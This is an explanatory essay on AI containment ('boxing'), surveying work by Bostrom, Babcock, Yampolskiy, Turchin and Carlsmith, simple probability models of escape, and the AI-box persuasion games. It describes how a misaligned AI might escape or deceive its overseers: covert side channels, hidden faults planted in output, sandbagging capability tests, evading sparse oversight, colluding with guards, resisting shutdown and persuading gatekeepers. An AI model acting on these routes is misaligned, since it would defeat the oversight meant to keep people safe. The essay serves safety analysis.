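# Why AI containment weakens as capability grows, and why the output of a contained AI is hard to use safely

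## What it means to keep an AI in a box

AI containment means running an artificial intelligence behind physical and software barriers, so that it can affect the world only through paths its operators chose. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "boxing" and "confinement" as synonyms for it. People usually contain a system because they aren't sure what it will try to do, and it seems prudent to limit what a capable program can reach while they find out.

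A simple example of a boxed AI is a computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no machinery under its control. Someone types a question, the computer prints an answer, and one person reads the answer and decides what to do about it.

The room, the missing network cable and the software restrictions on the program together make up the *box*. In *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of very capable AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) divides containment into physical containment, which keeps the system away from devices it could act with, and informational containment, which restricts what information gets out. A *channel* is any path by which the system can influence something outside, whether or not anyone intended it. The printed answer is an intended channel, but others are easy to miss. Bostrom points out that a program with no transmitter might still produce radio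 waves by moving electrons through its circuits in particular patterns. A metal mesh around the machine closes that channel, but other equally odd ones may remain. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) adds more ordinary possible channels, such as deleted files that remain in a disk's free space and data that survives from one test to the next.

The person who reads the answers is the *gatekeeper*. An *oracle* is an AI meant only to answer questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to Bostrom. Oracles are often kept in boxes, but the word "oracle" describes a system's purpose rather than what surrounds it. A search engine, for example, is a crude oracle with no box.

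Finally, a system is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. This does not require malice. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this in the 2016 paper with a thought experiment about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks, that is trained only to get a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, so the system could use them to reach the largest score the game's four-byte field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or a little over two billion. It might stop there. But some test software copies the score into a wider number format before passing it on, so the system could get a still higher score by breaking out of the game console's environment and running code on the computer underneath. It would then have escaped from two restricted environments,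 with an enormous jump in score each time. Now running on an ordinary server, it might discover the internet and all the other games of Mario with poor scores. What it did next could be harmless or a serious problem, even though no one had given it a hostile goal.

### The two jobs of a box

A box has to stop the AI from influencing the world in ways its operators did not choose, while still letting useful answers out. Discussions of containment tend to focus on the first requirement, which resembles ordinary computer security. The second is stranger because the operators want the AI to affect the world.

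Operators could cut every channel and let the machine run with nobody reading its output, but Bostrom calls such a system "rather useless". Scientists could learn from it only by examining it, and that opens a channel, because its power consumption, its memory use and the traces it leaves after shutdown all carry information. A system that expected to be examined could malfunction in whatever way made someone most likely to switch it on again. Any box worth building therefore has at least one channel, and its operators are exposed to whatever comes through it.

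This is why the first job can succeed while the second fails. Suppose the locked room is perfect, with no stray radio signals and no flaws in the software. The gatekeeper asks for a better control program for a town's water-treatment plant, and the computer prints forty pages. They look excellent, but page 31 has a fault that appears only under a rare combination of flow and temperature. The gatekeeper misses it, engineers install the program, and some months later the water is unsafe to drink. Containment held throughout, since all the output went through the one channel the operators had approved, to the one person whose job was to read it.

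The fault might be an honest mistake or deliberate. The difference hardly matters to the people drinking the water, but it matters a great deal to the gatekeeper. Ordinary review catches a fair share of honest mistakes, which aren't placed to avoid detection. A misaligned system that understood its reader could put the fault where that reader was least likely to look.

The obvious remedy is to narrow the channel, but this can make the system less useful. Babcock and colleagues grade containment methods by how much they burden developers. "Light" containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. "Medium" containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and "heavy" containment severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. Restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment. It would make it much harder for the system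 to persuade people to let it out, but it would also remove most of the reasons for having the system. In 2016 they thought that light measures were enough for the research of the day, and were all that developers were likely to adopt. They doubted that light measures would suffice for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. If they are right, containment will become more burdensome as systems get more capable, and operators will lose much of the systems' usefulness.

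### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

Boxing is one answer to what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how a project can make sure that the superintelligence it is building will not harm the project's interests. He sorts the answers into *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants to do. In the locked room, taking away the network cable is capability control. Motivation selection would mean building a machine that would not use a cable if it found one.

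Boxing is one form of capability control. Developers can also *stunt* a system by running it on slow hardware or withholding information from it. They can set *tripwires*, which are automatic tests that shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity; one of Bostrom's suggestions is a fake network port that leads only to an off switch. They can also arrange incentives so that the system gains more by cooperating than by rebelling. To shape the system's motivations, developers might write down rules or goals directly, or give the system goals so modest that it has little use for power, which Bostrom calls "domesticity". They might instead give it a procedure for working out what its goals should be, or start from a mind whose values are already decent, such as a human mind, and enhance it.

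Bostrom says physical confinement is easy to implement, works with designs whose makers never thought about safety, and combines with almost any other precaution. He also considers it unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But he wants developers to treat it as the "icing on the cake", and he describes capability control in general as "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". His main reason is that unless people plan to confine a superintelligence forever, it will eventually act freely, and from then on their safety will depend on its goals.

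Developers also have limited time to fix a boxed system's goals. A superintelligent system may be able to resist attempts to change its goals, and Bostrom argues that it would usually have a reason to, because with different goals it would no longer pursue its present ones. The extra time a box provides is therefore most useful early on, while the system is still weak enough to correct.

A heavily stunted AI is safe, but it does not stop another project from building one without the restrictions. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, makes the same complaint about boxes and tripwires, which seem to "just stall a superintelligence" until a less careful project overtakes the careful one. The notes also raise the possibility that this is too pessimistic. If operators found the right way to interact with it, a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as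 one that shared their goals, or it might at least help them reach a more stable situation. Much depends on whether this is possible, and that is a question about the second job of the box, since a stalled superintelligence can help only through its answers.

None of this is a case for leaving the box out. Bostrom recommends pairing it with modest goals, so that the system cannot easily escape and would not want to if it could, on the grounds that several independent safeguards improve the odds. "Independent" needs some care here. The chance of a harmful escape is

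P(bad goals) × P(the box fails, given bad goals).

Suppose, for illustration, that developers get an AI's goals wrong one time in ten, and that a box fails one time in ten when the program inside isn't trying to escape. Multiplying the two gives a 1 percent chance that both safeguards fail. But a system with bad goals may well search for flaws in its box, so the second factor should be the box's failure rate *under attack*. If that rate is, say, one in two, the chance of both failing rises to 5 percent. Two safeguards are still better than one, but by less than the first calculation suggests, and the advantage shrinks as the system gets better at searching.

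Many people's first reaction is that somebody could just pull the plug. Brian Clegg, in a review quoted in the *Superintelligence 13* notes, thought that Bostrom's book gave too little attention to basic ways of doing this, up to and including shutting down the power station. Babcock and colleagues agree that current software is easy to interrupt, but they reply that a system that understands its situation can look for ways around the off switch, and that keeping the switch working is a large part of containment. Even a switch that works perfectly doesn't help if nobody has a reason to use it, as in the water-treatment example.

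### From a leakproof world to a test container

The *Guidelines* cite an early doubt about confinement from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who called it "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. More systematic discussion began around 2010 with the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagined creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, watching how it behaved, and giving it access to the real world only if it proved benign. He concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible or at least pointless, because an AI that is useful or interesting to people must affect them in some way. He also thought that information should not leak *in*, since a system that had read human texts could learn to predict its observers. He still thought an approximation was worth pursuing in the early stages.

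Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom followed in 2012 with a long paper on oracles, *Thinking Inside the Box*. According to *Oracle AI*, they proposed a conceptual architecture for an oracle and discussed physical security, manipulation of the staff, ways to measure the oracle's accuracy and which questions are safe to ask. Armstrong's *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* compares an oracle with a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. Both are plainly dangerous at superhuman levels. An oracle looks more benign because it only answers questions, but Armstrong notes that owners could use it selfishly or destructively, and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves.

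The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn Chalmers's puzzle into a defined technical problem. *Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) proposes a protocol for a more secure confinement environment, which he says "might delay" the harmful effects of superintelligence while allowing people to benefit from it. A box is meant to prevent harm as well as let people benefit from the AI, but Yampolskiy claims only that his protocol might delay the harm.

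Yampolskiy then moved the subject closer to everyday engineering in the 2017 *Guidelines*, written with James Babcock and János Kramár. The paper says that containment is not a long-term solution, but defends it as a tool for testing and developing systems with sturdier safety properties, namely value learning and corrigibility. *Value learning* means programming a system to learn what humans value and to further it. *Corrigibility* means programming it to help its creators find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. A system with both properties would not need a box, but experience with software suggests that developers will not build such a system on the first attempt, so they need containment for the earlier attempts.

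A container for testing an AI has to do more than confine it. The 2016 paper calls for a container that blocks unintended channels and protects the log files, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation it actually performed rather than something it chose to display. Developers should be able to rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result, and to wipe the hardware clean afterwards. The system should be unable to remove its tripwires or study them in detail. Babcock and colleagues observe that disconnecting the machine from the internet achieves almost none of this.

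This view is in tension with Bostrom's. He argues that watching an AI in a secure setting and releasing it after a good record fails, because a system that can plan can behave well until it no longer has to. Babcock and colleagues do not really dispute the premise, since their own list of likely subgoals for a system under test includes passing, even when the test is for a property the system lacks. The two positions are compatible if developers do not expect too much from a test. A good container gives them a useful, accurate record of what the system did, and one they could not trust without the container, but they cannot learn from that record what the same system would do outside. The container also has to hold during the test, possibly around a system considerably more intelligent than the developers expected, since one reason for the test is to find out how capable the system is.

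### How capable is the system in the box?

Two levels of ability matter most. A *mildly superhuman* system is better than the best human experts at a given task, but expert teams with good tools can still follow what it does. A *superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The gap is large, and a safeguard that works on a mildly superhuman system may be worthless against a superintelligence.

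Real systems do not improve evenly across all abilities. The *Guidelines* mention Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was superhuman at chess but worse than people at everything else. Bostrom imagines a mathematical oracle that accepts questions only in a formal language and almost instantly solves problems that would take all mathematicians a century of joint work. Such a machine might be very bad at finding a flaw in an operating system or guessing what would persuade a gatekeeper. General intelligence is therefore too coarse a measure for judging containment. Whether the barriers hold depends mainly on the system's ability to break into computers and influence people. Whether its answers can be used safely depends mainly on the gap between its skill at the task and the gatekeeper's skill at checking the result. A system could be far ahead in one of these respects and behind in the other.

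It matters that the AI's ability is narrow, not just its data. Bostrom thinks it would be imprudent to rely mainly on giving a general superintelligence only facts about peptide chemistry, because a sufficiently intelligent system could infer much else from them. Which peptides people have studied, and how precisely, is evidence about their instruments, the technology used to make those instruments, and the society that wanted the answers.

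## Why a box that holds a weak system may not hold a strong one

Bostrom expected a boxed superintelligence to get free eventually: "sooner or later, it will out." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, quotes the line to explain why people who work on AI safety have traditionally distrusted boxes. Their argument allows that a box can hold a weak system. It concerns what happens to the same box as the system inside gets better, and it has four premises:

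1. Every real box has flaws that its builders do not know about.
2. A more capable system is more likely to find one of them, while the box is only as good as the people who built it.
3. The system can try again and again, and one success is enough.
4. The system has some reason to try.

If all four are true, the chance that a given box holds will fall as the system inside becomes more capable. Someone could accept this conclusion and still think a catastrophe unlikely, because it concerns only escape. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, the kind of diagram engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant could fail. On this tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions, one of which is failed containment. Two of the others are that people fail to give the system safe goals and that nothing deters it from acting on the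 goals it has.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence for unknown flaws comes mostly from complicated software. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the limits developers sometimes put on AI-run code are "regularly broken". It cites a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. Nobody designed those frameworks to hold a hostile AI, so they are better evidence about ordinary software than about the best box anyone could build. But a clean record is weak evidence that a box has no flaws. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) gives the example of the space shuttle, which worked on its first flight and failed on its 25th.

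A system that is better at the skills an escape requires will almost certainly find more flaws in its box, provided there are more to find. Skill doesn't help once there are no flaws left. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a superintelligence can do no better than draw against a child who has learned the game properly. The advantage of greater skill depends on how much is left to discover about the box, so the first claim is much stronger for a large, complicated box than for a tiny one.

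Operators have some control over how often the system can try. They can wipe its memory between sessions, ask it fewer questions and shut it down after a failed attempt. Repeated attempts are also dangerous mainly when they differ, since repeating one attack on an unchanged box usually achieves nothing. But operators may not notice the attempts. Carlsmith says that oversight can be too scarce or too slow. *Option control*, an earlier version of his essay, gives the example of a system that needs five bad actions to copy itself out of a laboratory, while overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that all five go unchecked is 0.999⁵, or 99.5 percent. If the system needed a thousand bad actions, the overseers would catch at least one about 63 percent of the time, but that helps only if they can react before the system has finished.

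The last premise, that the system has a reason to try, usually rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Some philosophers doubt that the existing arguments, including the mathematical theorems, establish a version strong enough to predict catastrophe. But expecting a system to try to leave a box requires a much weaker claim. The Mario-playing system had a reason to leave as soon as a higher score was available outside, and AI agents got out onto the internet during tests in 2026.

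In Carlsmith's framework, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one, and the appeal of a rogue option depends partly on its chance of success. A weak system with bad goals may therefore stay in its box because an escape attempt would fail. As it becomes more capable, it gains a reason to try even if its goals stay the same, so operators can infer very little from its earlier good behavior.

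### A toy model

Some arithmetic shows how the premises work together. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a box has m barriers, and that the system escapes only if it gets through all of them in one session. In each session it breaches any given barrier with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through all of them with probability pᵐ, so the box survives a session with probability 1 − pᵐ, and it survives N sessions with probability

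(1 − pᵐ)ᴺ.

A more capable system has a higher p. For N = 10,000 sessions, the results are as follows.

| Chance of breaching one barrier (p) | Survival with 3 barriers | Survival with 6 barriers | Barriers needed for 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | over 99.999% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99% | 6 |
| 0.5 | practically zero | practically zero | 20 |
| 0.9 | practically zero | practically zero | 132 |

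At p = 0.01, the system has a one-in-a-million chance of breaching all three barriers in a session, and the box will very probably last over many sessions. If p rises to 0.1, that chance is a thousand times higher, and the system will almost certainly escape over the same number of sessions. Adding three more barriers brings the chance back to one in a million, which is why building in layers is attractive. But if each barrier fails nine times out of ten, it takes 132 barriers to reach one in a million, and it is hard to devise that many different ways to confine a computer.

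The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the system can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. Suppose that the operators notice one failed attempt in ten and then shut the system down for good. With three barriers and p = 0.1, the system has one chance in a thousand of escaping in each session and about one chance in ten of being caught, so the operators usually shut it down before it escapes. The chance that it ever escapes falls to about 1 percent, no matter how many sessions they had planned. Vermeer and Heitzenrater defend layered safeguards on similar grounds in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an article on their work for the research organization RAND. They argue that each layer takes effort to get past and makes detection more likely. Their argument depends on the attacker being unable to hide its failures. If the operators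 notice only one failed attempt in a thousand, the chance of escape rises to about even.

The model is also too optimistic, because it treats the barriers as independent. A single flaw may open all of them, for instance if they all run on the same operating system or one administrator holds every password. Suppose the system has one chance in 10,000 per session of finding such a flaw. The box with three barriers and p = 0.01 then has about a 36.4 percent chance of surviving 10,000 sessions, down from 99 percent. Adding 97 more barriers would raise that to only about 36.8 percent.

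Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about alignment techniques, ways of training or designing an AI so that it does not cause harm. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when the failures are independent, but one time in ten when they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques at once, although the techniques differ a good deal. One condition is an extreme or sudden jump in capability, past the level at which a technique works.

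A jump in capability would threaten a box's barriers in much the same way, though Dung and Mai were not studying boxes. The same people often build all the barriers in a box, and a system that outthinks them at one barrier will probably outthink them at the next. The scaling argument therefore depends mainly on whether the barriers fail independently. If they do, builders can keep ahead of an improving system for quite a while by adding more, but if the barriers share a flaw, adding more achieves almost nothing until the builders find it.

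### Layers borrowed from nuclear power

Turchin tried to describe the best possible box by collecting more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranging them like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. A reactor's physical design makes a runaway reaction hard to start. If one starts, emergency rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons. Other systems cool or flood a damaged reactor, and a concrete building and an exclusion zone limit the harm if those fail. The layers are fairly independent because they act at different stages of an accident and work by different physical means.

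Turchin's design for containing AI has four levels. Developers first choose a design that fails safely. They then watch for a "treacherous turn", when the system starts working against them, and keep it from improving itself. Next they isolate it from the outside world, and finally they prepare ways to stop it after an escape. Isolation is what most people mean by a box, and Turchin gives it only "something like 10 per cent" probability of stopping a malevolent AI. He has more confidence in catching the turn early, because a system must decide to hide its thoughts before it starts hiding them, and an observer who could read those thoughts might see the decision. He acknowledges that most current neural networks are too opaque for this.

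Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000. Turchin also tries a harsher assumption, in which about 30 measures each fail nine times out of ten, and gets a 4.2 percent chance that all of them fail. Both figures assume that the failures are independent, as he notes. He also reports Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying small probabilities like this, which is that a powerful enough agent may get through every stage or find a route that bypasses them. The comparison with a reactor is weakest here, because an AI may look for gaps in its containment, which a chain reaction does not do.

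If the 4.2 percent applies to each use, ten uses bring the chance of at least one failure to about 35 percent. Turchin's answer is to use a powerful AI as rarely as possible, which helps because each use adds risk. If each question to an oracle carries a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, people have about a 90 percent chance of asking 1,000 questions without one. But if each safety measure fails nine times out of ten, developers would need 88 independent measures to get the risk per question that low. Turchin does not expect the design to hold a superintelligence. He thinks its main use is to stop a system of roughly human level from becoming one.

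### Faster prisoners and stranger ones

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied with a thought experiment in which a person is confined to their house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had "little doubt" that within a few years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

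At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner can spend five years on a plan in under three minutes, and more than a thousand years pass for it while a guard is home for the night. Yet the prisoner is no cleverer than the masters. Operators own the hardware, so they can run the system more slowly, and they can also ration its answers. The prisoner still needs the masters to take its advice, however long it thinks.

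Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and expected "strong superhumanity" to be different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after living through a thousand years. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on LessWrong, illustrates how people could be in the dog's position. Someone from the 10th century who had to guess how people in the 20th would cool their houses might suggest a cooler site, or a stream through the living room. They would not suggest air conditioning, and even if they saw an exact blueprint they would not expect it to work, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. An agent is "strongly uncontainable" in a domain when it has options there that its keepers would not expect to succeed, even if told exactly what those options were.

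Carlsmith separates two difficulties that such options create. Humans may be unable to think of a strategy in advance, and so cannot build a wall against it, though good guards can still stop it. They may also be unable to recognize a strategy as harmful while the system is carrying it out, which leaves human guards with nothing to react to.

How worrying this is depends on how much remains unknown in the relevant domain. Chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is far less well understood, and the entry treats it as a likely source of surprises. Computers are somewhere in between. People designed them and have still been surprised by their physics, as with Rowhammer, a memory chip fault that checking the software alone would not have revealed. A program that repeatedly reads the same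 rows of memory can flip bits in neighboring rows that it has no permission to access.

### Prisons, simple cages and cleverer guards

Prison guards don't have to be cleverer than the inmates, because they outnumber any one inmate and have walls to help them. People might similarly contain an AI smarter than they are, as long as they can recognize an escape attempt. They may well be able to do that with a mildly superhuman system. The comparison is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because even the most brilliant inmate thinks at human speed and has a body that a locked door will stop.

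Prisons also became secure partly because people learned from escapes, which usually don't threaten the whole society. Builders of AI boxes can learn the same way while escapes are minor. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, repeats a warning that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. That is a reason to practice on weak systems, although it is unclear how much of the practice would carry over to strong ones.

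Another reply is that a simple box has few flaws to find. Every feature is a possible way out, so builders should leave features out instead of adding safeguards to monitor them. Commenters on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a LessWrong post, call this "security by omission". One of them compares it to a nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb chiefly because it lacks the parts of a bomb. A computer with no network hardware is safer than one with a firewall for the same reason. If the box is simple, greater intelligence gives the system no advantage, and the first premise of the scaling argument is false.

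It is hard to make a useful computer that simple. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a companion to the LessWrong entry, points out that every computer sits inside an "extremely complicated real world", so a cage can be simple on paper but complicated as a physical object. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a sandboxed oracle's options could be "too small and flat" to include anything interesting, and whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a sandbox, with no rich output channel, is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent. The simple cage looks strongest for a small machine with one fixed task and weakest for a data center running a large general model. It also covers only unintended channels, since the operators still need an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers have stopped trying to build such cages and instead connect their systems to the internet and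 let them run code, because doing so is useful and profitable. This criticism of developers does not show that such a cage would fail if someone built one.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater go further, suggesting that some safeguards could rest on limits of computation, information theory and physics, which would bind a superintelligence too. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan gains abilities, up to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and change their encryption. They end up using a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text gives no clue to what the message says, however intelligent AIvan is.

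For that one barrier, p does not rise with capability. AIvan would have to steal the key or get it from a person, so the arrangement's safety still depends on more ordinary barriers. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their view a hypothesis and do not promise perfect containment. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their RAND report, welcomes it as an attempt to revive an approach that many had dismissed. The example is easier than the problem facing a box's operators, though, because Alice and Bob want nothing from AIvan and never have to read its answers.

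Builders can also verify a box formally, which means proving mathematically that its software meets its specification. No general procedure can do this for every possible program, but builders can write a program that they can prove correct. A sound proof rules out whole classes of software flaws, however capable the attacker is. But it covers only a mathematical model of the machine, and Rowhammer exploits physical behavior of the memory chip that the model leaves out. A commenter on the LessWrong post about unsafe AGI says that "provably secure" designs typically turn out not to be secure, because the theory omits some aspect of the physical system. This is a reason to combine proofs with other barriers.

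The last reply is that defenders can use AI too. They can use one system to look for flaws in a box before they switch on the next system, and then to monitor that system as it runs. The strength of the box would no longer depend only on human ability, and p might even fall from one generation to the next. Carlsmith thinks that blocking a superintelligence's strategies will require superhuman help of this kind. He distinguishes "trusted" labor, which people can assume is not working against them, from "untrusted" labor, which might be. Humans and very weak AIs such as GPT-4 count as trusted, but another copy of the AI in the box does not.

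The reply works if people can combine trusted labor into a sufficiently capable guard. If they have to rely on untrusted guards, the guards might cooperate with the contained AI. *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one, in which case a group of guards strong enough to stop one could also take over together. The essay calls this "worryingly plausible" but not fully obvious. Operators can try to prevent cooperation by slipping fake bad outputs in among the real ones to check that the guards flag them, restricting communication between the guards and the contained AI, and having trusted reviewers check the outputs as well. Carlsmith is still pessimistic about using untrusted guards on superintelligences, but more hopeful about using them on weaker systems.

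### The window between useful and uncontainable

Because boxes work best on systems of moderate ability, many proposals depend on a range of capability in which a system is strong enough to be useful but too weak to escape. For a given task and box, this range exists if the task requires less capability than escaping does. A better box or an easier task widens the range.

*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* is optimistic because prototypes tend to be slow and fragile. It argues that the first AGI will probably resemble the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, more than Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Developers might then have several years to experiment on contained systems before any of them could improve itself explosively. Turchin suggests that a safe operating level is equal to about ten people working together and considers anything equal to more than a thousand people unsafe,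 which leaves a hundredfold range in which the box may or may not hold. He calls the lower figure an "intuitive bet", based on how many people one boss typically controls in a small organization.

Carlsmith is interested in a "sweet spot" of AIs that could not disempower humanity, given the precautions in place, but could make civilization far more competent. People could use these AIs to strengthen their defenses before building anything more powerful, which he considers one of humanity's most promising paths. He thinks anyone who builds a full superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motives by then.

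Skeptics reply that useful and dangerous abilities come together. An AI that can design a secure successor has to understand how attackers think, and one that can design advanced molecular machines may well be able to discover something like Rowhammer. This is plausible for a general system, but less so for a narrow one like Bostrom's mathematical oracle. Uneven abilities can also hurt the developers. Carlsmith warns that they may give a system well short of superintelligence some strategies that humans cannot detect. Developers also need something worth asking for inside the window, and some people doubt that any answer humans could check would be decisive.

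*An AI-in-a-box success model*, another forum post, proposes a plan for using the window. Its precautions include short outputs, a shielded computer with no network connection, and as little information as possible about the operators. The operators also restart the AI often from its original trained state, so that it forgets whoever has been questioning it. They make the long-term plans themselves and ask only technical questions whose answers they can test quickly, without taking irreversible steps. For example, they could ask for a method for predicting short-term stock prices and test it by seeing whether it makes money.

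But the plan also requires the AI to have particular motives. The AI could be "myopic", caring only about its reward for the current exchange, or "reversely aligned", preferring that its operators stay in power rather than lose control to another AI. The post concedes that an oracle with the opposite preference would give only unhelpful and manipulative answers. Much of the safety therefore comes from weakening the system's reason to escape, and the box is meant to cover the remaining risk. The post suggests that such motives are easier to instill than a full set of human values, which may well be true, but a reader replied that there was no known way to verify or enforce myopia.

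Even if the window exists, developers have to know whether their system is inside it. A system that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Carlsmith suggests also predicting a system's abilities from its training data, its performance on other tasks and scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used in training and the resulting performance. Such predictions do not rely on the system's cooperation, but they can miss a sudden change. Turchin describes a case in which a confined AI becomes much more capable without new hardware or code, by finding a better way to analyze data. He also worries that a good containment system would encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments, as he says helmets encourage people to ride faster.

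The toy model shows roughly how much a hidden ability could raise the risk of escape. Suppose developers are 95 percent sure that their system has a 0.01 probability of breaching each barrier, and allow a 5 percent chance that it has been sandbagging and the true figure is 0.9. The average is 0.0545. If they cube this average for a box with three barriers, they get about a 0.016 percent chance of escape per session. The correct figure is 3.6 percent, more than 200 times higher, because if they have misjudged the system at one barrier, they have misjudged it at all three. Almost all of the risk comes from the 5 percent chance that the system is sandbagging, so making the barriers perfect against the weak system they believe they have would hardly reduce it.

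## The person who reads the output as a point of failure

The gatekeeper, who reads the system's output, is part of the box and may also have the power to let the system out. A gatekeeper with that power resembles the shared flaw in the toy model. If the system has a 1 percent chance of persuading the gatekeeper to release it, its chance of escape is at least 1 percent, however many other barriers its builders add.

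*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper on the dangers of opening a message from extraterrestrials, describes a hypothetical alien AI running on a computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. Even with these precautions, the weak point is the staff, who go home after work with their own feelings about what they have read.

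A milder case happened in 2022, when Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient and said so publicly. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treats this as accidental persuasion. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but Lemoine was persuaded even though his job was to examine the system.

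In point 36 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that people understand human minds very poorly, and that those minds are already subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and mania. A superintelligence might therefore defeat a reader by means the reader would not understand even after seeing the whole strategy. He too uses the air conditioner as an example. He concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems, because "the human operators are not secure systems."

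This is a good argument that minds have weaknesses nobody knows about. It is less clear that printed text can exploit them, since some weaknesses, such as optical illusions, need a picture. The system would also have to discover facts about people that people have not discovered themselves, perhaps from their writing alone. A superintelligence might manage that, but nobody can test it in advance, so the available evidence comes from weaker persuaders.

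### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a game to test whether a contained AI could persuade a person to release it. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper may resist by using bad logic, flatly refusing or dropping out of character, but must keep talking. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats.

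Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He had agreed to pay them $10 and $20 if they kept him in, and both had said they could not imagine anything that would change their minds. Other people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. He won the third game, lost the next two and stopped. The gatekeeper in the third game later said they had not cared about the money and had been curious about his methods, and doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

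In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported beating a gatekeeper called SoundLogic in 2013, after an earlier loss as the AI. Tuxedage then played two more games, partly to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. By Tuxedage's account, one of them lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, with a fee of $300 for playing and $750 for a win. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage's record as the AI was three wins and three losses. Tuxedage still thought gatekeepers should normally win, and knew of hardly any other wins by AI players among the many games people had played.

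*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game. The gatekeeper, a software engineer, had thought it impossible to lose to another human, but after about four hours let out a housemate who was playing the AI. They had put no money on the result and had not announced the game beforehand. Several unconvinced readers offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, one of them risking up to $100,000. Another reader, who had once won as gatekeeper, wondered how many others had won and not bothered to report it.

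The players rarely publish what they typed. Yudkowsky made secrecy the default because people who saw a winning argument would say it would not have worked on them, and overlook that a different one might. But secrecy also makes the wins hard to interpret. A gatekeeper might give in because the argument persuaded them or because they want others to take AI risk seriously. A third person read the log of Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic and confirmed that it followed the rules, which makes cheating less likely but does not show why the gatekeeper gave in. One commenter on the housemates' game suggested that a trusted outsider could read the log and publicly answer a few questions about it.

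In the games, some people who felt sure they would hold out gave way to another person's typed messages, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody would. The games cannot show how often this happens, because the players chose one another and what to report. They are also not evidence about machines, because a human always played the AI. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

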